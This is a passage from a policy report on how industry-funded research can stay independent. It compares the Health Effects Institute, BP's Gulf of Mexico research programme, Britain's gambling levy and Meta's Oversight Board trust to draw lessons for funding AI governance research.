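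The comparison is much weaker for the companies' knowledge and motives. Tobacco companies publicly denied a harm that many of their own scientists accepted, whereas many of AI's risks are still contested and some AI companies draw attention to them. Paying for research into an open question is not in itself a delaying tactic, though a company can use it as one.

AI also has large benefits, whereas cigarettes harm people when used as intended. Health researchers could reasonably treat fewer smokers as a good result, but AI researchers cannot assume the same about less use of AI, which might also mean slower medical research or worse software. A study that favours an AI company may be right, so universities that refused all AI company money would risk losing more useful work than the 17 public health schools did.

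AI researchers would also find it harder to refuse industry help. Researchers could show that smokers died younger without help from cigarette companies, but some AI research depends on access that only AI companies can give.

The foundation is probably a closer parallel than the council, because it studied products whose benefits and risks were still in dispute. Its purpose was based on the assumption that smokers needed alternative products, and it left out other ways to reduce smoking. AI companies could similarly endow an institute to study "how to build advanced AI safely". Its scholars could publish whatever they liked about testing and safeguards, but whether the companies should build such systems at all would fall outside their mandate.

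## A third party between industry money and scientists: vehicle emissions, the Gulf oil spill and gambling

The tobacco companies could set the purpose of both their research bodies because nobody outside the industry had a say. In three other industries, outsiders took over some of the funders' decisions. American carmakers share the cost of air pollution research with the government agency that regulates them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP promised $500 million for research and let a board of scientists choose the projects. Since April 2025, British law has required gambling companies to pay for research through a public body. None of these arrangements is an endowment, so they give some idea of how much independence researchers can have without one.

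### An institute that carmakers share with their regulator

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry disagreed about how much harm exhaust fumes do, and each had reason to distrust the other's science. The Health Effects Institute traces its origins to talks in 1978 and 1979 between EPA's administrator and the industry's chief executives, and it opened in 1980. By 1986, 24 car and engine makers were sharing its costs with EPA, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

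Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes the funding as typically "balanced" between EPA and the world's vehicle makers. EPA's part came to $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The sponsors and the scientists divide the decisions as follows:

1. EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board.
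2. The board appoints scientists to two committees without asking the sponsors for approval.
3. The research committee runs competitions and chooses which studies to fund.
4. The review committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, examines the finished work.
5. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the review committee's commentary.

Choosing the board is like choosing an arbitrator, whom both sides have to accept. Neither EPA nor the carmakers can fill the board with allies, but each can presumably keep out someone it strongly dislikes. In the earlier example of economists who disagree about AI licensing, the companies would reject the strongest supporters and a regulator would reject the strongest sceptics. Both sides would trust the remaining candidates, but the board might exclude someone whose unpopular view was correct.

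The first chair, who served until 2001, was Archibald Cox. He had already shown that he would stand up to a powerful employer. As a prosecutor during the Watergate scandal, he refused to drop his demand for the White House tapes, and President Nixon dismissed him for it.

One committee picks the studies and another judges the results, because scientists who have picked a study may be slow to admit that it went badly. Publishing all results stops a sponsor from suppressing a study, which a firewall around grant decisions alone would not do.

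Sharing the cost makes it harder for either sponsor to threaten to leave. If the carmakers stopped paying because they disliked a result, EPA would still have to regulate exhaust, and it could rely on research done without them. EPA also has a reason to stay, because companies find it harder to attack a rule based on research they helped pay for.

### Rechecking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work began with a dispute over two studies by other researchers. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found a death rate 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted.

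Two years later, Arden Pope and colleagues reported similar results from an American Cancer Society survey of more than 550,000 adults. The death rate was 17% higher in the places with the highest levels of fine particles than in those with the lowest. Fine particles are tiny specks of soot and other matter from sources such as engines, power stations and fires.

EPA relied heavily on both studies in 1997, when it set its first national standards for fine particles. Industry groups, including carmakers, fought the standards as expensive and poorly supported. They and their allies in Congress demanded the raw data, which included details of participants' health and deaths that the researchers had promised to keep confidential. If Harvard kept the data private, critics could say that the government was regulating based on secret evidence. But releasing it would have broken the promise and let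 opponents try one analysis after another until the effect disappeared.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute appointed a panel of experts, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers shared their data on condition that the team protect the participants' identities.

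Krewski's team first checked the original work for accuracy by comparing samples of the computer records with the paper questionnaires and death certificates, then repeating the calculations. It found some mistakes, but correcting them hardly changed the results. The excess death rate rose from 26% to 28% in the Six Cities study and from 17% to 18% in the American Cancer Society study.

The team then tried other statistical models and tested whether something else about the polluted cities, such as their income, climate or medical services, could explain the deaths. The link between particles and deaths held in almost all of these tests. The results, which the institute published in July 2000, also showed that the extra risk fell mainly on people with less education, for reasons that remained unclear. In the American Cancer Society data, deaths were also strongly linked to sulphur dioxide,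 a gas that comes largely from burning coal, and the link with particles weakened when the team allowed for the gas.

The main finding went against the carmakers, who paid about half of the institute's budget, and supported EPA, which paid most of the rest. It is therefore good evidence that industry money did not control the institute, but weaker evidence that the institute could stand up to EPA.

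A year earlier, in 1999, another of the institute's panels had examined studies of lung cancer among railway workers who had breathed diesel fumes. EPA was then assessing the public's cancer risk from diesel exhaust, and the panel concluded that the data were of very limited use for calculating it. This conclusion suited engine makers. The institute had therefore disappointed each of its main sponsors within about a year.

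The reanalysis settled whether the original researchers had calculated their results correctly. But Krewski's team studied the same people in the same cities, so any flaw in how the researchers had chosen them remained. The reanalysis also did not satisfy the most determined opponents. In 2013 the science committee of the US House of Representatives, under a Republican chairman, subpoenaed EPA for data from the same two studies.

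### Criticism, and a weaker partner

A 1986 GAO review found that the institute had 49 projects, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed four of them. Both EPA and the manufacturers thought its work was credible, but GAO suggested that the institute and EPA should talk more. A body that keeps its distance from a regulator may not know which findings the regulator needs, or when it needs them.

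A more basic objection is that two opposed funders do not represent everyone. People who live beside a motorway have an interest in the research but no say over the board, except through EPA. If carmakers and EPA both found a question awkward, balancing their influence would not help get it studied.

Even so, the institute has kept publishing findings awkward for its industry sponsors. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes research by Perry Hystad's team at Oregon State University on air pollution and births. The team found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to babies, while short-term local measures to cut congestion had made little difference.

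HEI Energy, an offshoot that studies oil and gas production, copied its parent's separate research and review committees. One of its first studies found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit dangerous exposure, a finding that might reassure both the industry and people living near wells.

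The financial balance has become less secure. The institute's accounts for the year to June 2025 show that EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme fell by almost half.

| Source of money | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
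| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

EPA paid more in total than the year before, but the increase was for energy research. Without the energy contracts, EPA's share of the money from the two sides fell from 45% to 30%. These shares are approximate because the accounts do not separate carmakers from other companies. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received and ended the year with $2.1 million that donors had not reserved for a particular purpose, enough for about seven weeks of spending.

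EPA's future was also in doubt. In July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which the institute lists as a sponsor. The American Thoracic Society reported that President Trump had proposed cutting EPA's 2026 budget by $4.98 billion. Senators supported a cut of only $479 million and praised the research office. The White House also proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by 52%.

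EPA still supports the institute. A federal grant record on HigherGov describes an EPA award to help pay for the institute's 2025–2030 research plan. In November 2026 the institute was inviting applications for three-year research awards and planning a conference for April 2027, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Announcements* (2026).

If EPA stopped paying, the two committees could carry on as before, but the carmakers would supply nearly all of the money for the main programme, and their threat to leave would be much more serious. The institute's independence depends partly on the government wanting the research, which the institute's founders could not guarantee.

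### BP's $500 million for the Gulf of Mexico

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP's chief scientist, Ellen Williams, called Rita Colwell, a microbiologist who had directed the National Science Foundation, America's main public funder of basic science. According to *Research Board*, from the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI), Williams asked her to chair a board that would direct research on the spill. On May 24, while the oil was still flowing, BP announced GoMRI, with $500 million to spend over ten years.

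BP handed out the first $45 million or so itself, so that scientists could collect samples before the oil dispersed. It provided the rest under a contract signed in March 2011 with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a nonprofit whose members are the governors of the five US Gulf Coast states. GoMRI (2015) published an annotated version of the contract, so the programme is much easier to examine than Facebook's institute in Munich.

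BP and the Alliance each appointed ten of the board's twenty members. All had to be recognised researchers, and neither BP's employees nor political appointees could serve. But BP and the Alliance could each dismiss any of their own appointees at any time without giving a reason. *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), an account by people involved in the programme, praises the board's continuity, so BP probably used this power rarely, if at all.

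When the board could not reach consensus, a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 14 of 20. BP's ten appointees could therefore have blocked any grant by voting together, but could not have approved one alone. If the board could not agree on how to spend a year's money, BP could move it to a later year or find another way to distribute it, after consulting the board.

BP gave up any say over individual grants. The board had "sole, independent authority" to choose projects, and every research team had to certify that BP had not suggested its project. Outside experts signed statements about conflicts of interest, then scored the proposals using a process adapted from the National Science Foundation's. The board chose from the highest-ranked proposals.

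BP kept more control over the general direction of the work. GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* required BP's approval for any change to the research themes. BP and the Alliance also had to approve the text of each call for proposals, which set out the criteria for choosing between applicants.

The five themes covered where the oil went, how it broke down, its effects on wildlife and habitats, its effects on public health, and technology for dealing with spills. None of them covered how to prevent a blowout. They also did not mention how fast oil was leaving the well, which was one of the main topics when more than 200 scientists met in Louisiana in June 2010 to discuss research on the disaster.

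The size of the spill mattered to BP because American law set fines of up to $4,300 per barrel. Legal proceedings put the spill at 3.19 million barrels, whereas most scientists thought it was closer to 5 million. At the highest rate, the difference would have been worth almost $8 billion in fines. The question may have been left out of the mandate for an innocent reason, since government scientists were already working on it. But the example shows how valuable control over a mandate can be to a funder, even one that never reviews grant applications.

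### Publication and data

Researchers could publish without BP's permission unless their work used the company's confidential information. In that case, they had to show BP a draft 60 days before any other outsider saw it, and BP could require them to delete the confidential parts. BP could also ask for a delay of up to 60 days while a university applied for a patent.

These terms are fairly ordinary for industry-funded science, but the first could matter more in AI research. An oceanographer can measure oil in seawater without BP's help, whereas the exception could cover most of a paper based on an AI company's internal records.

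GoMRI also required researchers to put their data in a public archive within a year of collecting it or when they published, whichever came first. This rule is a good safeguard against a funding effect because other scientists can rerun an analysis without having to trust the people who did it. A similar rule would have made a dispute like the one over the Six Cities study much less likely, although medical records would still have needed some protection.

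By 2021 the programme had paid for more than 1,500 peer-reviewed papers and 3,000 datasets. More than 4,500 researchers in 17 countries had taken part. The board had awarded more than 100 grants, the largest of about $21 million. BP had originally planned for large groups of universities to do all the research, but the board gave some of the money to individual scientists and small teams.

Some of the findings were unwelcome to BP. In 2020, for example, a GoMRI-funded study by Igal Berenshtein, Claire Paris and colleagues showed that toxic oil had spread well beyond the area that satellites detected. One such paper does not rule out a funding effect across the 1,500 that GoMRI funded. A proper test would compare GoMRI's studies of dispersants, the chemicals BP used to break up the oil, with other funders' studies of the same chemicals.

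### When the ten years ended

BP's promise was firmer than Facebook's or Philip Morris International's, but BP paid the research teams' expected costs every quarter instead of handing over the whole sum at once. It could leave the programme if the board judged that the work lacked quality or progress, if the research strayed from the call for proposals, or if someone misused the money. BP had to give 90 days' notice of its concerns, but the contract let it leave if they were "not resolved to BP's satisfaction".

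BP stayed for the programme's full term, and the programme then closed as planned. Before it closed, the board paid for 20 workshops at which some 600 experts summarised what they had learned. Any money that researchers had not spent or committed went back to BP under the contract. The programme had set aside enough to run its data archive until 2030, and the archive now also stores data from several other Gulf research programmes.

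The programme's fixed end date gave it an advantage over an endowment, because nobody had to decide whether it had become unproductive or outlived its usefulness. BP also had no renewal to offer in return for gentler findings. But another funder will have to pay for research into the spill's slow effects, such as illness among clean-up workers decades later.

One candidate, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, received a separate $500 million from the same disaster. The money came from agreements settling criminal charges against BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, and was for a 30-year Gulf Research Program. The program's work includes making offshore drilling safer, a subject missing from GoMRI's themes. The mandates probably differ in this way because prosecutors negotiated the program's, while changes to GoMRI's needed BP's consent.

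### Britain's gambling levy

Before April 2025, British gambling licences required companies to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but each company could decide how much. Most of the money went to the charity GambleAware, formerly the Responsible Gambling Trust. For a time its chairman, Neil Goulden, also chaired the Association of British Bookmakers.

In 2013 the anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy and two colleagues at Goldsmiths, University of London, interviewed researchers, policymakers and people in the gambling industry. They reported that gambling research relied heavily on industry support and that researchers struggled to get data from companies. They also thought the field paid too much attention to problem gamblers and too little to the products. Similarly, social media research papers with industry ties examined users more often than platforms.

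Interviews can show what researchers believe about their field, but not how the research would have looked with other funding. GambleAware maintained that the industry had no influence over its work. Campaigners complained about the charity to its regulator, the Charity Commission, which closed the case without finding wrongdoing. As with the Partnership on AI, the evidence about who had a say and which questions went unasked was stronger than the evidence of slanted findings.

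In 2020 a House of Lords committee called for a compulsory levy, and the government proposed one in April 2023. DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance*, from the ministry responsible for gambling, gives the aim as "increased, trusted and sustainable" funding. The levy took effect in April 2025. It is a percentage of what a company keeps from customers' stakes after paying out winnings:

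- 1.1% for online gambling companies
- 0.5% for casinos and betting shops
- 0.1% or 0.2% for others, such as bingo halls, arcades and bookmakers at racecourses

The first two rates are slightly higher than the 1% and 0.4% in *The Statutory Levy*, an explanation of the plans by GamCare, a charity that treats problem gamblers. GamCare gave the target as £90–100 million a year by 2027. According to the government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the National Lottery is exempt because it operates under its own laws and already contributes to good causes.

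The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reported that half goes to treatment and 30% to prevention. The remaining 20% goes to research through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission's own studies. An online company that keeps £500 million of its customers' stakes pays £5.5 million, including £1.1 million for research, and has no say over who receives that money.

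UKRI expects to spend an average of £20 million a year on gambling research from 2025 to 2030. UKRI (2025) began by offering up to 30 grants, each worth up to £50,000, for six-month reviews of existing evidence. In May 2026 it launched a network of 19 research partnerships and a centre to coordinate them, according to University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. Heather Wardle, the Glasgow professor who leads the centre, called the new money a "vital reset" in Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*. It is too early to judge whether the partnerships' findings differ from those of research under the voluntary system.

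GambleAware lost its main role and announced in July 2025 that it would close by March 2026. Britain's gambling researchers had a new public funder to turn to, unlike the scientists at the Council for Tobacco Research, whose firewall did not cover the lawyers' special projects.

### Whether companies can return as partners

The first dispute was over a call for research partnerships. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* reported complaints that the rules allowed industry partners. UKRI explained that the call's definition of a business applied to every sector, not just gambling. Will Prochaska, a campaigner for gambling reform, welcomed the clarification but said organisations funded by gambling companies could still take part.

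In its reply, UKRI ruled out funding any licensed company that pays the levy or letting one host an award. Researchers could still work with companies if they showed that the work was independent and served the public interest. A complete ban would have been simpler, but it could have cut researchers off from the records of individual bets, which the companies hold. The levy does not in itself oblige companies to share data, so researchers may need their cooperation for some of the most useful studies.

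In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025), the minister Stephanie Peacock said that ministers at her department and the Treasury can decide how to divide the levy. They could therefore reduce the share for research.

The government also chose the mandate, which is to understand and reduce gambling-related harm. That seems reasonable for a levy on an industry that can ruin people's lives, but it could bias research in the opposite direction from industry money. Scholars whose grants depend on public concern about gambling have some incentive to find more harm. As with industry funding, the best protection is open data and reviewers who don't care what the result is.

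### The three arrangements compared

| Means of influence | Health Effects Institute | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | British gambling levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of money | EPA and the carmakers each decide whether to keep paying | BP promised ten years of money and could leave on certain grounds | No company can refuse, but politicians can change or end the levy |
| Appointments | EPA and the carmakers agree on the board | BP and the Gulf states' alliance each appointed half the board | A public research funder runs the programme |
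| Mandate | Health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollution | Five themes, which the board could change only with BP's consent | Gambling-related harm, as the government decided |
| Choice of researchers and questions | Research committee | The board, after outside review | UKRI, after outside review |
| Access to data | By agreement, as in the Six Cities reanalysis | Public archive for grantees' data, with limits on BP's confidential information | The levy gives researchers no right to companies' records |
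| Value of the asset given | Cash | Cash, with no adjustment for inflation | Cash that rises and falls with gambling revenue |

All three arrangements kept companies out of the choice of individual studies, which suggests that this is the easiest means of influence to remove. They were less successful at keeping companies from influencing the mandate. BP could veto changes to it, and carmakers and EPA had both helped create the institute that studies them. Only the gambling levy took the mandate away from companies entirely, by giving it to politicians.

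The levy also has the defect of rewarding researchers, very slightly, when gamblers lose more money. If research led to new rules that cut the industry's revenue by 10%, the research programme would lose 10% of its income. The effect is much weaker than with a gift of one company's shares, because the levy covers the whole industry and ministers can raise the rates.

### What AI governance could copy

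The Six Cities reanalysis is probably the easiest part to copy, because it needs neither an endowment nor a new law. AI companies publish studies based on confidential records of how people use their products, and outsiders often cannot check the findings. A company and its critics could agree on a third party that would appoint a research team, give it the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish whatever the team found. The company would have to promise access before anyone knew the result. Without a legal duty, companies with something to hide would probably refuse, but each refusal would be public.

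Copying the whole Health Effects Institute would be harder because it needs two funders with opposed interests. Carmakers took part knowing that the EPA would regulate exhaust anyway. AI companies would have a similar motive if they faced a regulator with the power and budget to set binding standards. Without such a regulator, insurers might take its place. An insurer that covers damage caused by AI loses money if it underestimates the danger, although it might not mind if customers overestimated the danger.

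EPA's falling grants also suggest that both sides should pay some years in advance. If they split Wallsten's $12 million annual budget equally, a three-year deposit would cost each $18 million. The institute would then have three years to find a replacement if either side left.

GoMRI is the closest of the three to Wallsten's proposal, because a company promised a large sum and scientists chose how to spend it. An AI company could improve on BP's terms by

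- paying the whole sum into a trust at the start,
- giving up the power to dismiss board members, and
- letting the board change the research themes without its consent.

A ten-year fund would also cost less than half as much as Wallsten's endowment. The main difficulty is that an AI company might not be as generous as BP without a disaster of its own. BP made its offer five weeks after an explosion, when it badly needed public trust. Waiting for a disaster would defeat much of the purpose of the research, which is to help prevent one. Prosecutors could add research money to a settlement in the meantime, as they did with the National Academies' programme, but such settlements depend on a company committing a crime, so nobody can plan an institute around them.

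A levy is the strongest alternative to an endowment because it settles how to get the companies to pay, which Wallsten's plan leaves open. No company could leave the cost to its rivals, and the rate could be tiny. If AI companies had combined revenue of $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.024% would raise $12 million.

Legislators would have to decide what to tax. Gambling companies need licences and already report what they keep from stakes, whereas a large technology company may earn money from AI through advertising, cloud computing and office software. The computing power used to train models would be easier to measure, but a levy on it would miss companies that build products on models made by others. Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for independent assessments used capital spending. Companies already report the total, but they would still have to separate out the part for AI.

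The legislature would also have to protect the money from the government of the day. It could write the research share into the law and name a distributor at arm's length from ministers. Changing either would then require a public vote, though a hostile majority could still repeal the levy.

A temporary levy could avoid that risk by building an endowment. A levy of $25 million a year for ten years would raise the $250 million that Wallsten wants, before any investment returns. The companies could lobby against it throughout those years, and the institute would need other income until the fund was large enough. But if each year's money went straight into an irrevocable trust, an early repeal would stop only the later payments.

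## Meta's Oversight Board trust and its election research

In October 2019 Meta created the Oversight Board Trust, an irrevocable trust that uses Meta's money to fund a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions about what users may post.

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts and is not a research body. Users can appeal those decisions to the board, and Meta refers difficult cases to it. In July 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) described itself as 20 experts from around the world whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, and Meta has to respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

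The trust seems to be the closest thing any technology company has built to the endowment Wallsten proposes, and he praises it. It also gives some idea of how much control a company can keep when it gives money away irrevocably.

Meta took a different approach to independence in research on the 2020 US election. The outside academics were not paid by the company, but they needed its data to do the work.

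### What the trust agreement allows

Meta's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) is the original trust agreement. Meta and the trustees have changed it six times since, and the version that the Oversight Board (2025) publishes dates from December 2025. The corporate trustee is a financial firm that holds and invests the trust's money. Several individual trustees decide how to use the money and also manage the company that runs the Board.

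Under clause 1.4, neither Meta nor any other contributor can revoke the trust. Meta could make the trust much more independent by giving up its remaining powers, which the same clause lets it do in writing at any time. Clause 5.6 makes such a release permanent.

Under clause 1.2, no one has to add money to the trust, except that Meta must pay the insurance premiums of the people who manage the Board's company if the trust runs short. The trustees can tell Meta that the Board needs more money, but clause 6.13 leaves the decision to Meta's "sole and absolute discretion".

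Meta also has to consent to any amendment of the trust agreement, under clause 1.5, and of the Board's charter, under clause 2.4. Changing the charter, which sets out the Board's powers and which decisions it can review, requires a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board's members as well. This protects the Board fairly well, because Meta cannot narrow the Board's powers alone, but the Board also needs the agreement of Meta and the trustees to widen them.

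Clause 3 lets Meta take any asset out of the trust if it puts in property of equal value. The individual trustees decide whether the values match. In 2019 this was the corporate trustee's job. The clause's purpose is innocent: it makes Meta pay the income tax on the trust's earnings, which leaves more money for the Board.

The wording would still let Meta replace the trust's investments with its own shares. Under clause 4.2, the corporate trustee would then need Meta's consent to sell those shares, and the Board's budget would rise and fall with Meta's share price. Meta isn't known to have done this. A research endowment could prevent it by excluding the donor's shares from any swap, or by not allowing swaps at all.

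Clause 5.4 lists the actions that need Meta's consent. Apart from amendments, the most important are

- adopting a new investment plan,
- selling the trust's property,
- setting up a new company,
- moving money to another trust with a similar purpose,
- moving the trust to another state or country, and
- removing the corporate trustee.

Meta can attach conditions to its consent, but it has no say over the Board's rulings. The trustees can also pay the Board's running costs without Meta's consent.

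If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, clause 8 sends the remaining money to organisations that protect free expression. Meta and the individual trustees choose these organisations together. This is better than BP's contract for research in the Gulf of Mexico, which returned unspent money to the company, but Meta could still prevent an organisation it disliked from receiving the money.

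### Meta's power over the trustees

Meta points out on its website that it cannot fire Board members, but the trustees can, and Meta chooses the trustees. It fills every trustee vacancy, although it cannot appoint a serving Board member. The agreement now allows three to six individual trustees, whereas the maximum in 2019 was eleven. Meta also names the chair, whose vote breaks ties.

A majority of the individual trustees can remove a colleague for any reason. Meta can remove a trustee if anyone, in any country, files a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct, even if the complaint does not lead to a charge.

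Meta can also direct a trustee to resign without giving a reason, but only at certain times. In October 2020 Meta and the trustees shortened the trustees' terms, which gave the company more frequent chances to use this power. The December 2025 version keeps the power and lengthens the period in which Meta can use it.

| Version | Length of terms | When Meta can direct a resignation |
|---|---|---|
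| October 2019 | One year for the first trustee, otherwise five years | A six-month period around the end of each term |
| October 2020 | Two years, then three years at a time | A six-month period around the end of each term |
| December 2025 | Two years, then three years at a time | The last six months of every term, and apparently the first twelve months of each later term |

The last entry is slightly uncertain because the published text gives the period as "sixtwelve (612) months", which looks like an edit from six to twelve that left the old text in. If twelve is right, Meta can direct a resignation during 18 of the 36 months in a three-year term, compared with about six months in every five years under the original agreement.

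Suppose the Board publishes a harsh report and Meta urges the trustees to cut the Board's staff. A trustee who refuses in the tenth month of a new term could lose the post, and its fee of at least $200,000 a year, before the year ends. The trustees do not decide cases, so this pressure would affect the Board only indirectly. Meta may have good reasons to want to be able to replace a poor trustee, but a company that funds a research institute does not need this power, because the other trustees can remove a colleague who does the job badly.

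### Four rounds of money

Meta announced its first contribution to the Oversight Board trust in 2019 and its second in 2022. The Board described the second as part of an "ongoing" commitment and stressed that Meta could not take the money back.

| Year | What Meta promised |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million |
| 2022 | $150 million |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years |
| 2026 | A further sum, reportedly $13 million, to keep the Board running through 2028 |

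The Board was already shrinking before the latest round of cuts. In April 2024, it told some employees that their jobs were at risk, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*.

The larger threat became public in April 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. It also reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028, and that staff expected more layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* reported that Meta would prefer not to end all funding, but Platformer's sources did not know what the Board would have to change to get more money. That uncertainty could lead the Board to hold back, like the research director awaiting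 the December budget meeting.

On May 28, 2026, the Board announced that Meta would fund its work through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza thanked Meta for its leadership and said the money would go into the irrevocable trust, but did not give the amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, citing Reuters. At the rate Meta promised in 2024, that would last about five months.

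The announcement also did not mean that Meta had paid in full for the period. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) cited an Engadget report that Meta had paid only half of an already reduced sum for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

The public figures are hard to reconcile. Engadget put Meta's total contributions at more than $280 million, but the first two promises alone add up to that amount, so the figure may leave out later payments. It is also unclear how Meta's 2026 cuts fit with its promise of at least $30 million a year for three years, since the reports do not give the years it covered.

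### Why irrevocability did not prevent the cuts

Meta did not break the irrevocability clause, because it took nothing back. It only became less willing to add money, as clause 1.2 allows. The agreement describes the trust as perpetual, but Meta never gave it enough money to last. In practice, the trust has been a spend-down fund that Meta tops up every few years.

If the Board costs $30 million a year, it would need $600 million to cover that with a 5% annual draw, or $750 million if its investments earned 4% above inflation. A 5% draw on the $280 million Meta gave in its first two contributions would provide only $14 million a year.

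The Board would still have been much safer if Meta had paid the whole $280 million in 2019. With a real return of 4% and spending of $30 million a year, the money would have lasted about 12 years, until 2031. Because Meta paid in instalments, the Board needed to ask for more in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and Meta could reconsider each time.

The trust's investments may have made things worse. Under the original agreement, the money stayed in a fund of safe, short-term government debt unless Meta agreed to something else. Such a fund suits money that an institution will spend soon, but it can easily earn less than inflation. At a real return of zero, $280 million would have lasted about nine years instead of twelve. The corporate trustee now proposes an investment plan every year, but Meta and the individual trustees must both accept it.

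The Board could also look for other funders. Clause 1.2 lets any American person or company contribute without Meta's consent if the corporate trustee accepts the money. Meta has long encouraged the Board to seek other sources of funding, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

Companies are more likely to pay for advice on their own products than to support a body that reviews Meta's. Some AI companies had privately told the Board they were open to working with it, and in autumn 2025 the Board began talks with Meta about working with them. Meta had to approve changes to the Board's governing documents and had not agreed by April 2026. By then, no AI company had publicly shown interest.

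Meta had readily approved earlier changes, including one that let the trust pay for a new body to settle disputes over posts in Europe. The trust's purpose has also broadened since 2019, from decisions about content on Facebook's services to content on "one or more online platforms". But it is doubtful whether an AI chatbot counts as an online platform, and the charter might have to change even if it does.

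Meta's hesitation is understandable, because it has given Board members confidential briefings on how its moderation systems work and now competes fiercely with the companies they want to advise. Even so, Meta can both reduce the Board's income and stop it from earning a replacement. Wallsten's rule against donor vetoes would have kept Meta from blocking new income, but only a larger initial gift could have protected the Board from cuts.

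### The Board's criticism of Meta

The Board has continued to criticise Meta while depending on its money. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme. The Oversight Board at first said it "welcomes the news" and promised to review other changes Meta had announced the same morning. That April the Board sharply criticised how Meta had ended fact-checking and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

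In March 2026, with its budget already falling, the Board warned that the user-written notes Meta was using in place of fact-checking were "not a proper substitute". It criticised Meta again after the top-up in May. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported in October that the Board had condemned Meta's removal of posts about American protests against President Trump and about Brazil's election. Meta blamed the removals on technical glitches.

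These decisions are good evidence that people can publicly criticise a company that pays for their work, but weaker evidence that the money had no effect, because nobody knows what the Board would have written without it. Platformer suggested that the Board's independence might be weakening after a ruling on anti-trans posts that it called "a pass" for Meta. The ruling does not prove this, since the members may have believed that free speech protected the posts.

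Researchers could test whether Meta's cuts to the Board's budget affected its rulings by comparing how often it ruled against the company before and after the cuts began. They would have to account for changes in the cases, because Meta refers some of them to the Board. In April 2026, Platformer's sources said that these referrals had slowed.

Meta was saving money to pay for AI infrastructure and moving much of its content moderation from people to automated systems, so the cuts do not look like a punishment for any particular ruling. But an outsider could not easily tell an ordinary saving from a penalty, just as with Facebook's right to stop funding the Munich institute.

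A company may also tolerate criticism that it can ignore. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. In the trust agreement, Meta commits only to "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts. In a little over five years, the Board has received millions of requests and issued more than 200 such decisions, so each affects a tiny part of Meta's business.

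The Board's policy recommendations could matter much more. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* states that the company had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025. According to the Board, Meta has made at least some changes in response to about 75% of its recommendations. That rate is impressive, but some recommendations are surely easier to accept than others, and Meta did not consult the Board before its largest policy change, in January 2025.

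Checking the rate also requires information from Meta. Platformer has reported that the company is not always forthcoming with the data the Board needs to judge whether Meta is following its advice, a problem that more money would not solve.

### The 2020 election studies

In August 2020 Meta announced that outside academics would study how Facebook and Instagram affected the coming US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team of 17, who worked with Meta's researchers. Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics accepted no pay from the company.

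The team protected itself against interference in two main ways. It registered its questions and methods before analysing the results, so nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome test. The lead academics also had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could check drafts for breaches of privacy or of its legal obligations, but it could not block a paper because it disliked the findings.

These rules were about as good as those in any of the industry-funded research described so far, and the project produced experiments that outsiders could hardly have run alone. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues spent three months showing consenting users the newest posts first, instead of those chosen by Meta's algorithm. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part, including those who kept the normal feed.

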